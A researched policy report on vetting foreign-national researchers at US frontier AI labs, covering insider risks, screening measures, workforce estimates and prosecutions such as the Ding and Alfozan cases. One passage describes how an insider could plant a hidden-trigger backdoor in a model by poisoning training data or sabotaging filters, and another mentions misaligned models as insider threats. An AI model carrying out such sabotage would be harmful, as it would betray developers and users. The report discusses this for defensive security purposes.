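# Vetting foreign-national researchers at frontier AI labs

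## What is being proposed, and for whom?

Frontier labs are the companies that develop the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their American offices employ many researchers from abroad, especially from China. In 2026 legislators, officials and security researchers argued over how to vet these researchers, which means checking their history, contacts and finances before and during access to sensitive work. China hawks (officials, legislators and analysts who put competition with the Chinese state first in AI policy) want the labs better protected against theft and sabotage. So do AI safety advocates, who worry most about catastrophic harm from AI through misuse, accident or loss of human control. The two groups disagree, with each other and among themselves, about what this means for foreign staff. The proposals range from a name check that takes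 minutes to a ban on everyone of a given nationality.

### What an insider can take or damage

A model's weights, the numbers a trained model consists of, are the most portable thing of value in a frontier lab. Whoever copies them can run the model without paying for its training and without the developer's safeguards. Closed models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). As of December 2025, nobody had publicly documented a confirmed theft of weights. Mahmood (2026), in *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, his testimony to the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, said that insiders believe states regularly steal frontier weights. The claim comes from a 2025 report by the consultancy Gladstone AI and reflects what some people in the industry believe, with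 no identified case behind it.

Training methods, model designs and source code are harder to use than weights, since a rival has to turn them into a working system, but they are also harder to guard. Mahmood, who directs AI policy at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, pointed out that many engineers, researchers and support staff need them for daily work. In January 2026 a federal jury convicted the former Google engineer Linwei Ding of stealing more than two thousand pages of such material. NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* quoted unnamed people who said that anyone with access to OpenAI's code could see the technical details of many projects. OpenAI answered that it invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states.

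Unreleased models pose a different risk, because an employee can misuse one without copying anything. The version that staff use internally is typically more capable and less constrained than the public one. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* gives the example of an employee who, while testing a model for chemical, biological or cyber capabilities before release, draws out information that export-control law restricts. An unreleased model is probably no easier for an outside hacker to attack than the public one, and possibly harder, as *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) notes, but the employee already has access to it.

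An insider can also do damage without stealing anything. Someone with the right access could disable a model's safeguards or tamper with its training data so that it misbehaves when it meets a hidden trigger (a "backdoor"). Mahmood cited an October 2025 experiment in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of 13 billion parameters, and the number needed did not grow with the size of the model. He inferred that today's best models are just as exposed, which goes beyond what the experiment tested. Outsiders can also attempt this attack by posting text where a lab's web crawler will find it, but an insider could sabotage the filters that should catch such text. There is little public evidence of insider sabotage. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) gives one example, an intern who allegedly altered code to spoil a company's training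 runs, based on a Chinese news report that Reuters relayed.

Companies spend most of their security budgets on keeping outsiders out. An employee already has valid credentials and knows where things are, whereas an outside attacker must get through the perimeter and find the right systems without being noticed. An employee can also help an outside attacker by identifying the important machines or covering the attacker's tracks. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026) estimates that one compromised insider could steal years of research in minutes.

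Some technical controls do constrain insiders. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft standard for labs facing the best-resourced states. It would keep model weights in isolated enclaves whose outgoing connections physically lack the bandwidth to carry a model out, and would require two authorised people in the room at all times. Controls like these work best for weights, because weights are large. They do much less to protect a training method that a researcher can remember and explain to someone else, which is a large part of why debate keeps returning to who the researchers are.

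### Four groups that the debate runs together

A foreign national is anyone who is not a US citizen, whatever their immigration status. Export-control law uses the narrower category of "foreign person", which means a non-citizen who is neither a permanent resident nor protected as a refugee or asylee. When a company shows controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States, the law treats this as an export to that person's country, called a "deemed export". "Chinese-born" refers only to birthplace, and a Chinese-born person may hold Chinese, American or any other citizenship.

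| Group | Foreign person under export control? | Eligible for a US security clearance? | Would a ban on Chinese citizens reach them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese-born US citizens | No | Yes | No |
| Permanent residents (green-card holders) | No | Normally no; limited access is possible | Only those with Chinese citizenship, and only if the rule counts permanent residents |
| Chinese citizens on visas | Yes | No | Yes |
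| Nationals of third countries | Yes, unless permanent residents or protected as refugees or asylees | Normally no | No |

The categories do not match the arguments for vetting. Mahmood worries about Chinese staff because, on his reading, Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law obliges every Chinese citizen to cooperate with state intelligence work. That obligation would apply equally to Chinese citizens with green cards and those on visas, but the deemed-export rule covers only those on visas. The rule also covers a Canadian on a visa, who is not subject to Article 7. Neither Article 7 nor the deemed-export rule applies to a naturalised American who grew up in Shanghai, though she may have parents there whom an intelligence service could threaten.

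Published statistics also blur the difference between nationality and place of study. Mahmood told the committee that about 38 per cent of top AI researchers at American labs and research institutions took their first degree in China, and that the vast majority of these are "likely Chinese nationals". The 38 per cent figure doesn't show researchers' current nationality, and it covers universities as well as companies. Antena 3's *„China deja are spioni” în laboratoarele de AI ale SUA*, a Romanian report that relays the South China Morning Post, misstates it as the share of staff at American AI labs who are Chinese, which it puts at almost 40 per cent.

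In spring 2026, Senators Chuck Grassley and Jim Banks sent letters asking nine companies how many "PRC nationals" they employ and how many of those employees can access model weights. Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* described the senators' concern more broadly, as employees "with ties to China", a phrase that could cover a large share of researchers in the field, including American citizens.

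Third-country nationals got little attention until October 2026, when federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer. Prosecutors allege that he hid an audio recorder in an executive conference room. He is a Saudi citizen and a U.S. permanent resident (Mint, *AI national security threat*) who had lived in the United States for more than a decade (Dwoskin, Duncan and colleagues, *An FBI arrest revives fears that U.S. tech companies are hiring spies*, 2026). He pleaded not guilty on 6 November, and prosecutors have not charged him with espionage for a foreign government. Neither a ban on Chinese citizens nor the deemed-export rule would have applied to him. Foreign services also target people who are not foreigners. *Countering Insider Theft of National Security Technology* (2025), from the Intelligence and National Security Alliance, an association of intelligence contractors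 and officials, lists ordinary commercial employees, contractors and academics as targets alongside visa holders.

### The measures, from mildest to most severe

The mildest measure is list screening. The employer or a vendor compares every new hire's name with government lists of restricted parties and records the person's immigration status. This places almost no burden on the new hire. Contributors to Just Security think most employees of a frontier lab need no more than this.

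The next measure is the ordinary background check, which a commercial firm runs for the employer on candidates of any nationality. It typically covers criminal records and past employment. Gekker and colleagues argue that it cannot detect the risks that matter most here: debts that make someone open to blackmail, contacts with a foreign intelligence service, or family whom a government could pressure. Thiergart and colleagues propose that labs ask for much more through a "Private SF-86", a long disclosure form modelled on the one that applicants for US security clearances fill in. Every employee would complete it, and labs would also interview those closest to the model weights and their references.

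A review of foreign contacts is meant to address those gaps. The employer asks about regular travel to certain countries, continuing contact with their officials or citizens, and business or financial ties. US arms-export rules already provide for such screening in some cases, and under them nationality alone does not bar a person from controlled material. Under Just Security's proposal, the lab would review staff who query unreleased models or test them for weapons-related abilities. If the review were applied by role, as the proposal implies, it would also cover American citizens and would most burden those with relatives abroad.

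These measures mainly come before the employer decides to trust someone. *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025), a paper on personnel security and AI, has a separate category for measures that continue afterwards, chiefly continuous monitoring. The lab's own security staff watch account activity, repeat the background checks and look for changes in finances or travel. Thiergart and colleagues would rescreen people every 18 months at the lowest of five access levels and every 13 months at the highest, with more intrusive monitoring at higher levels. The monitoring would cover everyone, including citizens. The labs have begun hiring for this work. *Help wanted*, in The Straits Times, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia were advertising explicitly for counter-intelligence skills, mostly at salaries from $200,000 to about $500,000.

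A security clearance is a government decision that a person may see classified information. The company sponsors the applicant, and federal investigators examine the applicant's finances, foreign travel and contacts, drug use, social media and patterns of mental health treatment, sometimes with a polygraph. Officials then weigh the findings under the Security Executive Agent's *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017). The investigation goes far deeper than a private employer lawfully can, and lying in it can be a crime.

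Security clearances are normally open only to US citizens. The closest a permanent resident can get is the "limited access authorization" that a Department of Defense directive on contractor staff provides for immigrant aliens. A lab that required a clearance for work on its best models would therefore exclude nearly every foreign national, even without a rule about nationality. People who recommend "clearances for AI labs" do not always say whether they intend this. Gekker and colleagues leave open a second route, in which the government runs selected parts of the investigation, such as checks for links to foreign intelligence, without issuing a formal clearance. This route could in principle include non-citizens. Thiergart and colleagues list as unresolved the question of what screening would count as equivalent for non-citizens.

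Exclusion from certain roles is the first measure explicitly based on nationality. Labs would impose it under legal pressure. US policy is to deny arms-export licences for Chinese nationals, so labs may have to keep Chinese citizens who are foreign persons away from work designed to draw weapons-related output from a model, according to analysis in Just Security. Those employees would keep their general access to models.

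The most severe proposal is to exclude a whole nationality. In January 2026 eleven senators asked the Energy Secretary to bar Chinese citizens from the government's national laboratories. The Tribune's *US senators urge ban on Chinese citizens at national labs* reports that about 3,200 Chinese nationals, not counting permanent residents, received approval to work there in fiscal year 2024. The senators wrote that vetting would overwhelm the department's screeners and that Beijing could compel even scientists with no link to the state to hand over what they had learned (The Washington Times, 2026). At the frontier AI companies, administration officials reportedly suggested a broader bar on all foreign employees' access to the most advanced models. Industry objections kept it out of an executive order, but a separate Commerce Department order in June led Anthropic to cut off its foreign-person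 staff from two models for about two and a half weeks.

### Two camps, both divided

The hawks agree that the labs are a strategic asset, and a contributor to War on the Rocks (2025) complained that they still operate like commercial tech companies. But the hawks disagree about whether to remove people. Mahmood's testimony is one of the starkest accounts of the danger from Chinese staff, yet he asked Congress for minimum security standards, whistleblower protection and mock attacks led by the National Security Agency, not a ban. The eleven senators did ask for a ban, at the national laboratories. Grassley and Banks asked the companies what help they needed from government.

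On the other side, Thiergart and colleagues propose graded vetting, in which scrutiny depends on what a person can access. They also count misaligned AI models as a kind of insider threat. Gekker and colleagues, who include the head of the AI safety group Redwood Research, also tie checks to access, though their checks would cover foreign contacts, among other things. They collected rankings from industry leaders, officials and experts, who placed enhanced background checks tenth for cost-effectiveness and outside the top ten for importance.

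Others who fear AI itself talk more like the hawks. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 warning that AI might kill everyone, put the chance that China already has spies inside OpenAI and Anthropic at 90 per cent. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, called Coxon's claim irresponsible. Humans First, a group that campaigns for democratic control of AI, has described the labs' foreign staff as a national security threat.

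The companies take the opposite position. In April 2026, Katrina Mulligan of OpenAI's national security team called for an "accelerated pathway to citizenship" for foreign hires. Citizenship would make them eligible for clearances and exempt them from the deemed-export rule, but it would not change their families, finances or contacts abroad.

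## How much do US labs depend on researchers from abroad?

No frontier lab publishes a breakdown of its staff by nationality, so nobody outside the companies knows how many researchers a ban would remove. The companies could provide this figure, since they check immigration status when they hire. Outsiders have to estimate from rankings of prominent authors, samples of conference papers and a few lists of named teams. These sources all suggest that the labs depend heavily on people from abroad, but they count different things, and hardly any record citizenship.

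### What the published figures count

The most commonly cited figure is that about 70 per cent of leading US-based AI researchers are foreign-born or foreign-educated. It comes from *Voices of Innovation*, published by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. CSET ranked everyone who had published AI papers from an American institution between 2010 and 2021 by number of papers, by citations and by h-index (a measure that combines the two). The three top-100 lists together held 217 people. CSET then searched their CVs, LinkedIn profiles and biographies and counted anyone who was born abroad, went to high school abroad or held any foreign degree, so an American with a master's from Oxford would be included. Fifty of the 217 came from China, 14 from India, ten from the United Kingdom and nine from Taiwan.

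Just Security dates this figure to July 2023, but CSET recorded people's jobs and whereabouts as of September 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. Most of the 217 were late in their careers or retired, and about 74 per cent had worked mainly at universities in the years CSET covered. CSET makes no claim about anyone's immigration status, and some of the 70 per cent may have been American citizens for decades. The figure is good evidence that immigrants built much of American AI research, but weak evidence about who works at OpenAI or Anthropic now.

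The other much-quoted numbers come from MacroPolo, a think tank that the Paulson Institute has since closed. For *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*, MacroPolo traced the careers of people with papers at the December 2022 NeurIPS, one of the most selective machine-learning conferences. *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* reports a sample of 867 authors from 186 randomly chosen papers, with a margin of error of seven points. MacroPolo used the country of a person's first degree as a proxy for country of origin. On that measure, 47 per cent of authors came from China, up from 29 per cent in 2019.

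Among authors working in the United States, the Chinese-educated share rose from 27 to 38 per cent over the same three years, and 37 per cent had an American first degree (VnExpress' *How Chinese graduates fuel US dominance in AI*). Mahmood also gave the House committee a figure of 38 per cent, which would be four years old if it comes from the same data.

Two newer studies cover NeurIPS 2025. In Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (September 2026), Damien Ma and Binyi Yang followed 10,280 authors, about 40 per cent of the total. Of the roughly 3,500 who now work in the United States, 34 per cent took their first degree there, according to Hindustan Times' *The two-horse AI talent race*. About two-thirds therefore took their first degree abroad, which is close to CSET's 70 per cent, although the method and the people are different.

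The Economist applied MacroPolo's method to 600 papers from the same conference and found that about 35 per cent of US-affiliated authors had a Chinese first degree, as many as had an American one. This looks like a slight fall from 38 per cent. But Ma reported that the Chinese-educated share of US-based researchers had risen by four points, according to InfoCom's *Η Κίνα ξεπερνά τις ΗΠΑ στην απασχόληση κορυφαίων ερευνητών AI* (2026). Differences of three or four points are well within the error of the smaller samples, so we can say little more than that the share is somewhere above a third.

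Non-citizens made up nearly half of AI-relevant PhD graduates from American universities, according to the White House's *AI Talent Report* (2025). For computer science alone, Brookings' *Why China is winning in tech and what the US is overlooking* gives 59 per cent, counting only people on temporary visas. These figures describe the graduates labs recruit from, not lab staff. Many of these graduates later change status. CSET cites a finding that about 74 per cent of foreign-born graduates of top AI doctoral programmes planned to apply for permanent residency or citizenship.

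The claim that 72 per cent of Chinese-educated AI researchers work at American institutions is best ignored. Just Security and NSPC Batten (2026), a briefing sheet on AI talent, both state it, and the number appears in *The Global AI Talent Tracker*, a "Version 3.0" on a site presented as MacroPolo's archive. But MacroPolo announced when it closed that it would publish nothing new on its site. Ma and Yang found 69 per cent of Chinese-educated authors working in China, which leaves at most 31 per cent for the United States and everywhere else.

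Version 3.0 also says that 59 per cent of elite researchers are at American institutions and that 11 per cent of Chinese-educated researchers stay in China. In MacroPolo's 2019 data, these were the shares of *all* authors working in the United States and China respectively. *America's Big Lead in AI Research Is Built on Importing Researchers*, on the same site, is dated June 2020 but discusses a conference held in 2024. Somebody has evidently rewritten old material, and the 72 per cent figure has no visible basis.

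### Why conference authors are a poor stand-in for lab staff

Conference papers come largely from universities, and frontier labs publish less than they used to. The Economist notes that America's leading talent is increasingly concentrated in secretive labs, while Chinese academics often need top conference papers to win promotion. A sample of NeurIPS authors therefore misses some of the people the vetting debate is about and may overstate the Chinese share of the field. The sample also depends on who keeps a public profile, because Ma and Yang could follow only authors whose education and employer were listed in a structured form.

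MacroPolo's classification adds a smaller distortion by counting researchers in the American office of Tencent, the Chinese internet company, as working in the United States.

A first degree is also an unreliable guide to nationality. Counting by first degree misses Chinese citizens who came to America as undergraduates. Brookings' *US security and immigration policies threaten its AI leadership* gives the example of Ricky Wang, who went to school in Nanjing, studied at Berkeley and joined the core team behind OpenAI's video model Sora. The same method would count a Tsinghua graduate who became an American citizen fifteen years ago as Chinese. MacroPolo itself conflated the two measures when it described 42 per cent of its 2022 authors as "foreign nationals" working in a different country, although it had recorded where they studied and had no data on their citizenship.

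Lists of named staff are more direct evidence about the labs. When Meta set up its superintelligence lab in mid-2025, a leaked list described half of the researchers as being from China. The Economist found that 15 per cent of the 483 people credited on OpenAI's GPT-5 had at least one degree from a Chinese institution. The shares differ partly because Meta's list covered a small, newly recruited research group, while OpenAI's included marketing, design and leadership staff. The share among GPT-5's researchers alone is probably higher than 15 per cent.

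Looser counts mix ancestry with citizenship, so they don't show whom a ban on Chinese citizens would affect. 24tv.ua, a Ukrainian news site, includes both Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientist of Meta's lab, and Alexandr Wang, who runs it, among the lab's prominent people "of Chinese origin". Wang was born in the United States to Chinese immigrants. When OpenAI launched Images 2.0 in a livestream in April 2026, social media users said that at least half of the young Asian researchers around Sam Altman, the chief executive, were of Chinese descent, according to 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026), a Chinese news report.

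### Those who stay

The best evidence on whether Chinese researchers remain in America is a Carnegie Endowment study, *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025). It follows up on MacroPolo's sample of 675 authors from NeurIPS 2019, of whom 100 had taken a first degree in China and were working at American institutions at the time. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese companies or universities, and three had gone elsewhere. Historically, about 90 per cent of Chinese students who came to America for a doctorate stayed long term, a similar share, so years of tension between the two governments had changed little for this group.

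Forty-one of the 87 worked for companies, more than half of them at the seven largest American technology firms. Forty were professors, and six were still in training.

Of the ten who left, two founded companies, two took leading posts at large Chinese technology companies and five became professors at top universities. One of the founders, Yang Zhilin, finished a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and started Moonshot AI in 2023. Its Kimi models are among the strongest that anyone can download and run.

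*DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition* (Johnston and Zegart, 2026) gives a very different impression. Johnston and Zegart found that 70.3 per cent of the internationally mobile researchers behind the Chinese lab DeepSeek's papers had ended up in China. Most of the 13 who had spent five or more years in the United States went back, and a longer stay did not make people more likely to remain. Because people who write papers for a Chinese company mostly live in China, the sample will contain few of those who stayed in America. The study shows that American training has benefited a leading Chinese competitor, but Sheehan and Zhuang give the better guide to how likely a researcher in America is to leave.

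### Fewer arrivals

The 87 had all settled in America by 2019, and their staying is weak evidence of whether younger people still want to come. In 2019, 56 per cent of Chinese-educated NeurIPS authors worked or studied at American institutions. Since then the share who stay in China has risen from roughly a third to 58 per cent in 2022 and 68 per cent in 2025, on The Economist's count. The share of Chinese authors with a foreign graduate degree who had returned also rose, from 12 per cent by 2019 to 28 per cent by 2025. The 28 per cent figure doesn't contradict Sheehan and Zhuang, because it includes recent graduates and people who studied outside the United States.

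Between 2022 and 2025, the share of top AI researchers working in the United States fell from 46.4 to 34.2 per cent, while China's share rose from 27.1 to 40.6 per cent (The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds*).

Ma and Yang think that better opportunities in China and barriers to entering the United States both contribute. The barriers predate 2025. An order from Trump's first term keeps out some Chinese graduate students with ties to institutions that the US government links to China's military, and Ma has called for the order's repeal. The US allocates the H-1B, the main visa for skilled workers, by lottery, and Brookings put the approval rate at 14.6 per cent in fiscal 2024, down from 46.1 per cent three years earlier.

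KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* reports that since 2025 the Trump administration has tightened visa rules for immigrants and foreign students and begun revoking the visas of Chinese students with ties to their government. Purdue University withdrew offers to more than 100 graduate students, most of them Chinese, after lawmakers asked it to document researchers' ties to Chinese institutions. Earlier prosecutions of Chinese-origin scientists, many of which failed, had already made others feel unwelcome.

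It is hard to tell how much of the change comes from American policy. A Princeton student considering a job at ByteDance, TikTok's owner, told Nikkei Asia, "I can work on the frontier of AI development back in China, too." That was hardly true five or ten years ago. Early-career researchers who had moved back mentioned a strong job market and being near their families, though some complained to The Economist about long hours at Chinese firms and still thought America was better for research. Easier visas would presumably bring in some of the researchers who now stay away, but they wouldn't undo the growth of China's own industry.

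### What Beijing does to bring people back, and to keep them

The Chinese government recruits abroad through programs such as the Qiming Plan, which offers salaries above 700,000 yuan (about $100,000), research grants and help with housing. According to Just Security, Beijing has also courted top researchers with no previous connection to China. Few people would leave a frontier lab for such a salary, given that Meta was offering some recruits bonuses of $100 million. Chinese companies are probably the stronger draw. Ma says their pay is now fairly close to Silicon Valley's, and at NeurIPS 2025 in San Diego, ByteDance, Ant Group and Kuaishou all had booths to recruit Chinese graduates of American universities.

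In 2026 China also began requiring people who do important AI work at private firms to get approval for foreign travel, a rule that had previously applied to groups such as nuclear scientists and senior academics. Some AI engineers previously only had to report their trips. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI experts in private firms now required to secure approval*, which relays Bloomberg's reporting from May, states that there is no official list of roles and that officials seem to judge people by their value to China's AI ambitions. According to a later 24tv.ua article, which relays another outlet's account, specialists at Alibaba and DeepSeek need exit permits from 15 September. Under separate rules, the authorities can stop citizens who break Chinese export controls from leaving the country for months or years.

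These limits cut American labs off from some recruits working in China, and they give Chinese researchers in America a reason not to go home, since they might not be able to leave again. Tom's Hardware suggests that the limits could also push engineers to leave China before the rules apply to them. Nobody has yet measured any of these effects.

Few departures from the frontier labs to China are publicly documented. In the most prominent case, Yao Shunyu left OpenAI for Tencent and became its chief AI scientist. (A different researcher with the same name left Anthropic.) Moving to a competitor is legal and is not in itself evidence that someone took anything with them.

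### What a ban would cost a lab of 1,000 researchers

With no published staff figures, an estimate has to rest on assumptions, and the results below are only as good as these:

- **Chinese-educated researchers.** The low case is 15 per cent, the share among GPT-5's contributors. The high case is 35 per cent, the share among US-affiliated NeurIPS authors. The middle case is 25 per cent.
- **All foreign-educated researchers.** At NeurIPS 2025 about 66 per cent of US-based authors had a foreign first degree, 1.9 times the Chinese-educated share. Applying that ratio gives 28, 47 and 66 per cent.
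- **Immigration status.** This is a guess, since no lab has released the data. In the middle case 30 per cent of foreign-educated staff have become US citizens, 35 per cent hold green cards and 35 per cent are on visas. The low case uses 50, 30 and 20 per cent, and the high case 10, 40 and 50.
- **Nationality.** Everyone started out as a citizen of the country where they took their first degree, and the mix of statuses is the same for all nationalities.

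In the middle case, the lab has 250 Chinese-educated researchers. Seventy-five are now Americans, so a ban on all Chinese citizens would remove the other 175. The lab has 470 foreign-educated researchers in all, and a ban on foreign persons would remove the 35 per cent who are on visas, about 165.

| Whom the rule removes | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese citizens on visas | 30 | 90 | 175 |
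| All Chinese citizens, including green-card holders | 75 | 175 | 315 |
| All foreign persons (visa holders of any nationality) | 55 | 165 | 330 |
| All foreign nationals, including green-card holders | 140 | 330 | 595 |

A lab would lose about as many people under a ban on Chinese citizens that includes green-card holders as under a ban on foreign persons of every nationality. Whether a rule covers permanent residents therefore matters about as much as which countries it names. The bottom row approximates the loss if a lab required a full security clearance from every researcher. A team like the one on Meta's leaked list would lose more people than the table suggests. If half of its 1,000 researchers came from China, it would lose 350 under a ban on Chinese citizens, using the middle assumptions about status.

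The true figure could be higher, because the method misses Chinese citizens whose first degree is from an American university, as well as people who would quit in protest or never apply. It could be lower if labs have sponsored green cards faster than the middle case assumes. If the nine companies that Senators Grassley and Banks wrote to published their answers, broken down by immigration status, those figures would replace most of the guesswork.

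If a ban removed foreign researchers, labs would be slow to replace them. Of the 10,280 authors Ma and Yang followed, 5,903 took their first degree in China, 1,369 in the United States and 411 in India. About 90 per cent of those with American first degrees already work in the United States, so labs would mostly be hiring from each other and from universities. Some of the removed researchers would go to Chinese competitors and take with them what they remembered of the lab's training methods.

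Sheehan estimates that Chinese researchers do between a quarter and a third of American AI research, and he told Nikkei Asia that it was hard to imagine theft on a scale to match that contribution. This is a strong argument against a general ban, though it relies on a guess about thefts that may have gone undetected. It applies less to the small number of people who can copy model weights, because one theft by them could harm a lab far more than losing one researcher would.

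## How real is the insider threat, and can screening find it?

Public evidence about insiders at American technology companies comes mostly from prosecutions and lawsuits, so it covers only people who were caught. Of the five cases that recur in the argument over foreign staff, three involve AI work at Google, OpenAI and xAI, one involves phone processors, and one involves Twitter users' private data. No court has found in any of them that an employee took model weights, and no prosecutor has alleged that a foreign intelligence service got an agent hired at a frontier lab.

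### Linwei Ding at Google

The Ding case comes closest to a proven case of AI theft by an insider. Ding came to the United States in 2010 for a master's degree, worked for several Silicon Valley companies, joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and became a permanent resident in 2021, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. He is a Chinese citizen.

Between May 2022 and April 2023, Google engineer Linwei Ding copied confidential files into his personal Google Cloud account. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer for training large models, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported that a young Chinese company was courting him when the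 copying began. In 2023 he founded a company in China, Zhisuan, and told investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

Prosecutors said that he did not tell Google about either company, and that while he was in China promoting Zhisuan, an intern used his Google badge to make it look as if he was at the office. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former Defense Department official, told The Wire China that other cases show similar behaviour, though it is seldom so blatant.

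American law treats economic espionage as a separate crime from theft of trade secrets, and to prove it prosecutors must show that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. The jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of each. In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts and kept the theft counts. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) reports that he found no sign that any of Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government. Prosecutors had pointed to Ding's application for a Shanghai government "talent plan", which recruits specialists from abroad, but he applied in late 2023, months after the uploads they charged him for.

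On 1 September Judge Chhabria sentenced Ding to 12 months less a day in prison and two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay more than $189,000. The usual range was zero to six months, which the judge thought too low (NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*). Ding is appealing, and the State Department has since sanctioned his business network. His lawyers argued at trial that he never used, transferred or tried to sell the files. The thefts are established, subject to the appeal, but the link to the Chinese state is not, and the espionage verdict against Ding no longer stands.

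A background check in 2019 would have found an engineer with nine years in the country and an ordinary career, who was not yet involved with either Chinese company. A second check in 2022 or 2023 might have turned up his trip to China to visit the first company, but a form asking about outside jobs would have depended on him to disclose the two he was hiding. Google had better evidence in its own systems, where he had been uploading files to a personal account for almost a year.

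### Abdulrahman Alfozan at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026 OpenAI staff found an audio recorder, concealed in toilet paper, plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. The company's cameras had filmed Alfozan near the room on several dates, although he had no authority to attend meetings there, according to the complaint summarised in the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). FBI agents arrested him on 9 October, and OpenAI fired him the same day.

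Prosecutors have since described a much larger collection, with 540 recordings on one of his devices, dozens of them of meetings at OpenAI. They say he used AI to make transcripts, sorted them by date and uploaded some of the audio to Dropbox. At least one recording captured a meeting between OpenAI and a foreign government, according to Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, citing the Financial Times. Prosecutors also allege that he repeatedly asked Codex, an OpenAI software tool, about the company's dealings with Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, and with the Saudi communications ministry.

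The alleged Saudi connection rests on his contacts and travel. Prosecutors say he exchanged WhatsApp messages throughout 2025 and 2026 with a member of the Saudi royal family who wanted him for an AI project in the kingdom. When the royal wrote that Saudi Arabia needed him more than America did, he answered "100", meaning he agreed. He also said he would not leave OpenAI until his shares vested, according to ABC News' *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026). He had a one-way ticket to Saudi Arabia for 12 October.

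His lawyers say that he has "no special or covert ties to the Saudi government" and describe him as an over-curious tinkerer with no bad intentions. They say the trip was for parental leave and that he had an interview for US citizenship on 6 November. They told the court that some of the electronic devices agents found in his home monitored heating, water use and the cat's litter box (Metz and Mekelburg, in *OpenAI staffer accused of planting recording device in office denied bail*). His first lawyer, William Pernik, called the allegations "wholly out of character".

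The grand jury's indictment of 27 October charges him with intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison, but not with theft of trade secrets or espionage. In November prosecutors told the court that they were "not aware of any" evidence that he had spied, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government, though one of them also said that he had trade-secret material on his computer. Magistrate Judge Alex Tse, who had earlier kept him in jail as a flight risk, then ordered his release on a $1 million bond. Tse said the case so far contained no "spy story", according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. The trial is set for 20 January, and the defence plans to ask for a delay. OpenAI says it has no indication that he improperly accessed or removed weights, source code or customer data.

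When OpenAI hired him in July 2025, a commercial background check would have confirmed a degree from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and internships at Meta and Microsoft. A review of his foreign contacts would have found more. His lawyers say he made 20 trips to Saudi Arabia in five years, and Saudi newspapers had praised him as a technology pioneer. If the royal was already trying to recruit him, a direct question about job offers from foreign officials might have revealed that too, provided he answered truthfully.

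An interviewer in 2025 would have seen a man who visited his home country about four times a year and knew important people there, neither of which is misconduct. The interviewer might have kept him away from sensitive projects, but prosecutors say he already had no right to be in those meetings, so a formal restriction would have changed little. A routine check of the room found the recorder. OpenAI believes someone had installed it two days earlier, although the recordings go back through September.

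### The Iran indictment, Twitter and xAI

In February 2026 a federal grand jury indicted Samaneh Ghandali, her sister Soroor Ghandali and Samaneh's husband, Mohammadjavad Khosravi. The sisters had worked at Google and then at another technology company, and Khosravi worked at a third. Prosecutors allege that the three took trade secrets about the security of mobile processors, shared them through a messaging platform and sent confidential material to Iran. All three are presumed innocent. Press coverage described them as Iranian, but the US Department of Justice's *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies* gives no nationality or immigration status for them and names no Iranian agency as the recipient.

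Google's security systems detected Samaneh Ghandali's activity in August 2023, and Google cut off her access. Prosecutors say she then signed a false affidavit, and that she and her husband switched to photographing computer screens, which leaves fewer traces in a company's logs. She allegedly took about 24 photographs of her husband's work screen the night before the couple flew to Iran in December 2023.

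A check at hiring could have shown Google that close relatives worked for other chip companies, which is common in Silicon Valley. The next employer had a better chance because it could have asked Google why she left. Google might not have answered, though, as companies usually say little about former staff.

The Twitter case is older and better proven. Ahmad Abouammo managed Twitter's media partnerships in the Middle East from 2013 to 2015. Prosecutors said he gave a Saudi official private information about two dissidents in return for a $42,000 watch and two payments of $100,000. A jury convicted him in 2022, and a judge sentenced him to 42 months in prison. In June 2026 the Supreme Court overturned his conviction for falsifying an invoice because prosecutors had tried him in San Francisco for something he did in Seattle. His convictions for acting as an unregistered foreign agent and for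 fraud stand (The Straits Times, *US Supreme Court overturns ex-Twitter employee's obstruction conviction in Saudi spy case*).

Abouammo was a dual US-Lebanese citizen. His co-defendant Ali Alzabarah, who also worked at Twitter, is a Saudi national. Prosecutors believe he is in Saudi Arabia, and he has not stood trial. When the charges became public in 2019, Twitter said only "trained and vetted employees" could access sensitive account information, according to CNN's *Two former Twitter employees accused of spying for Saudi Arabia*.

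No check at hiring would have identified Abouammo, because the bribes came later. A citizens-only rule would have let him in. Repeated financial checks might have caught an unexplained $200,000, if he had deposited it in an account they covered.

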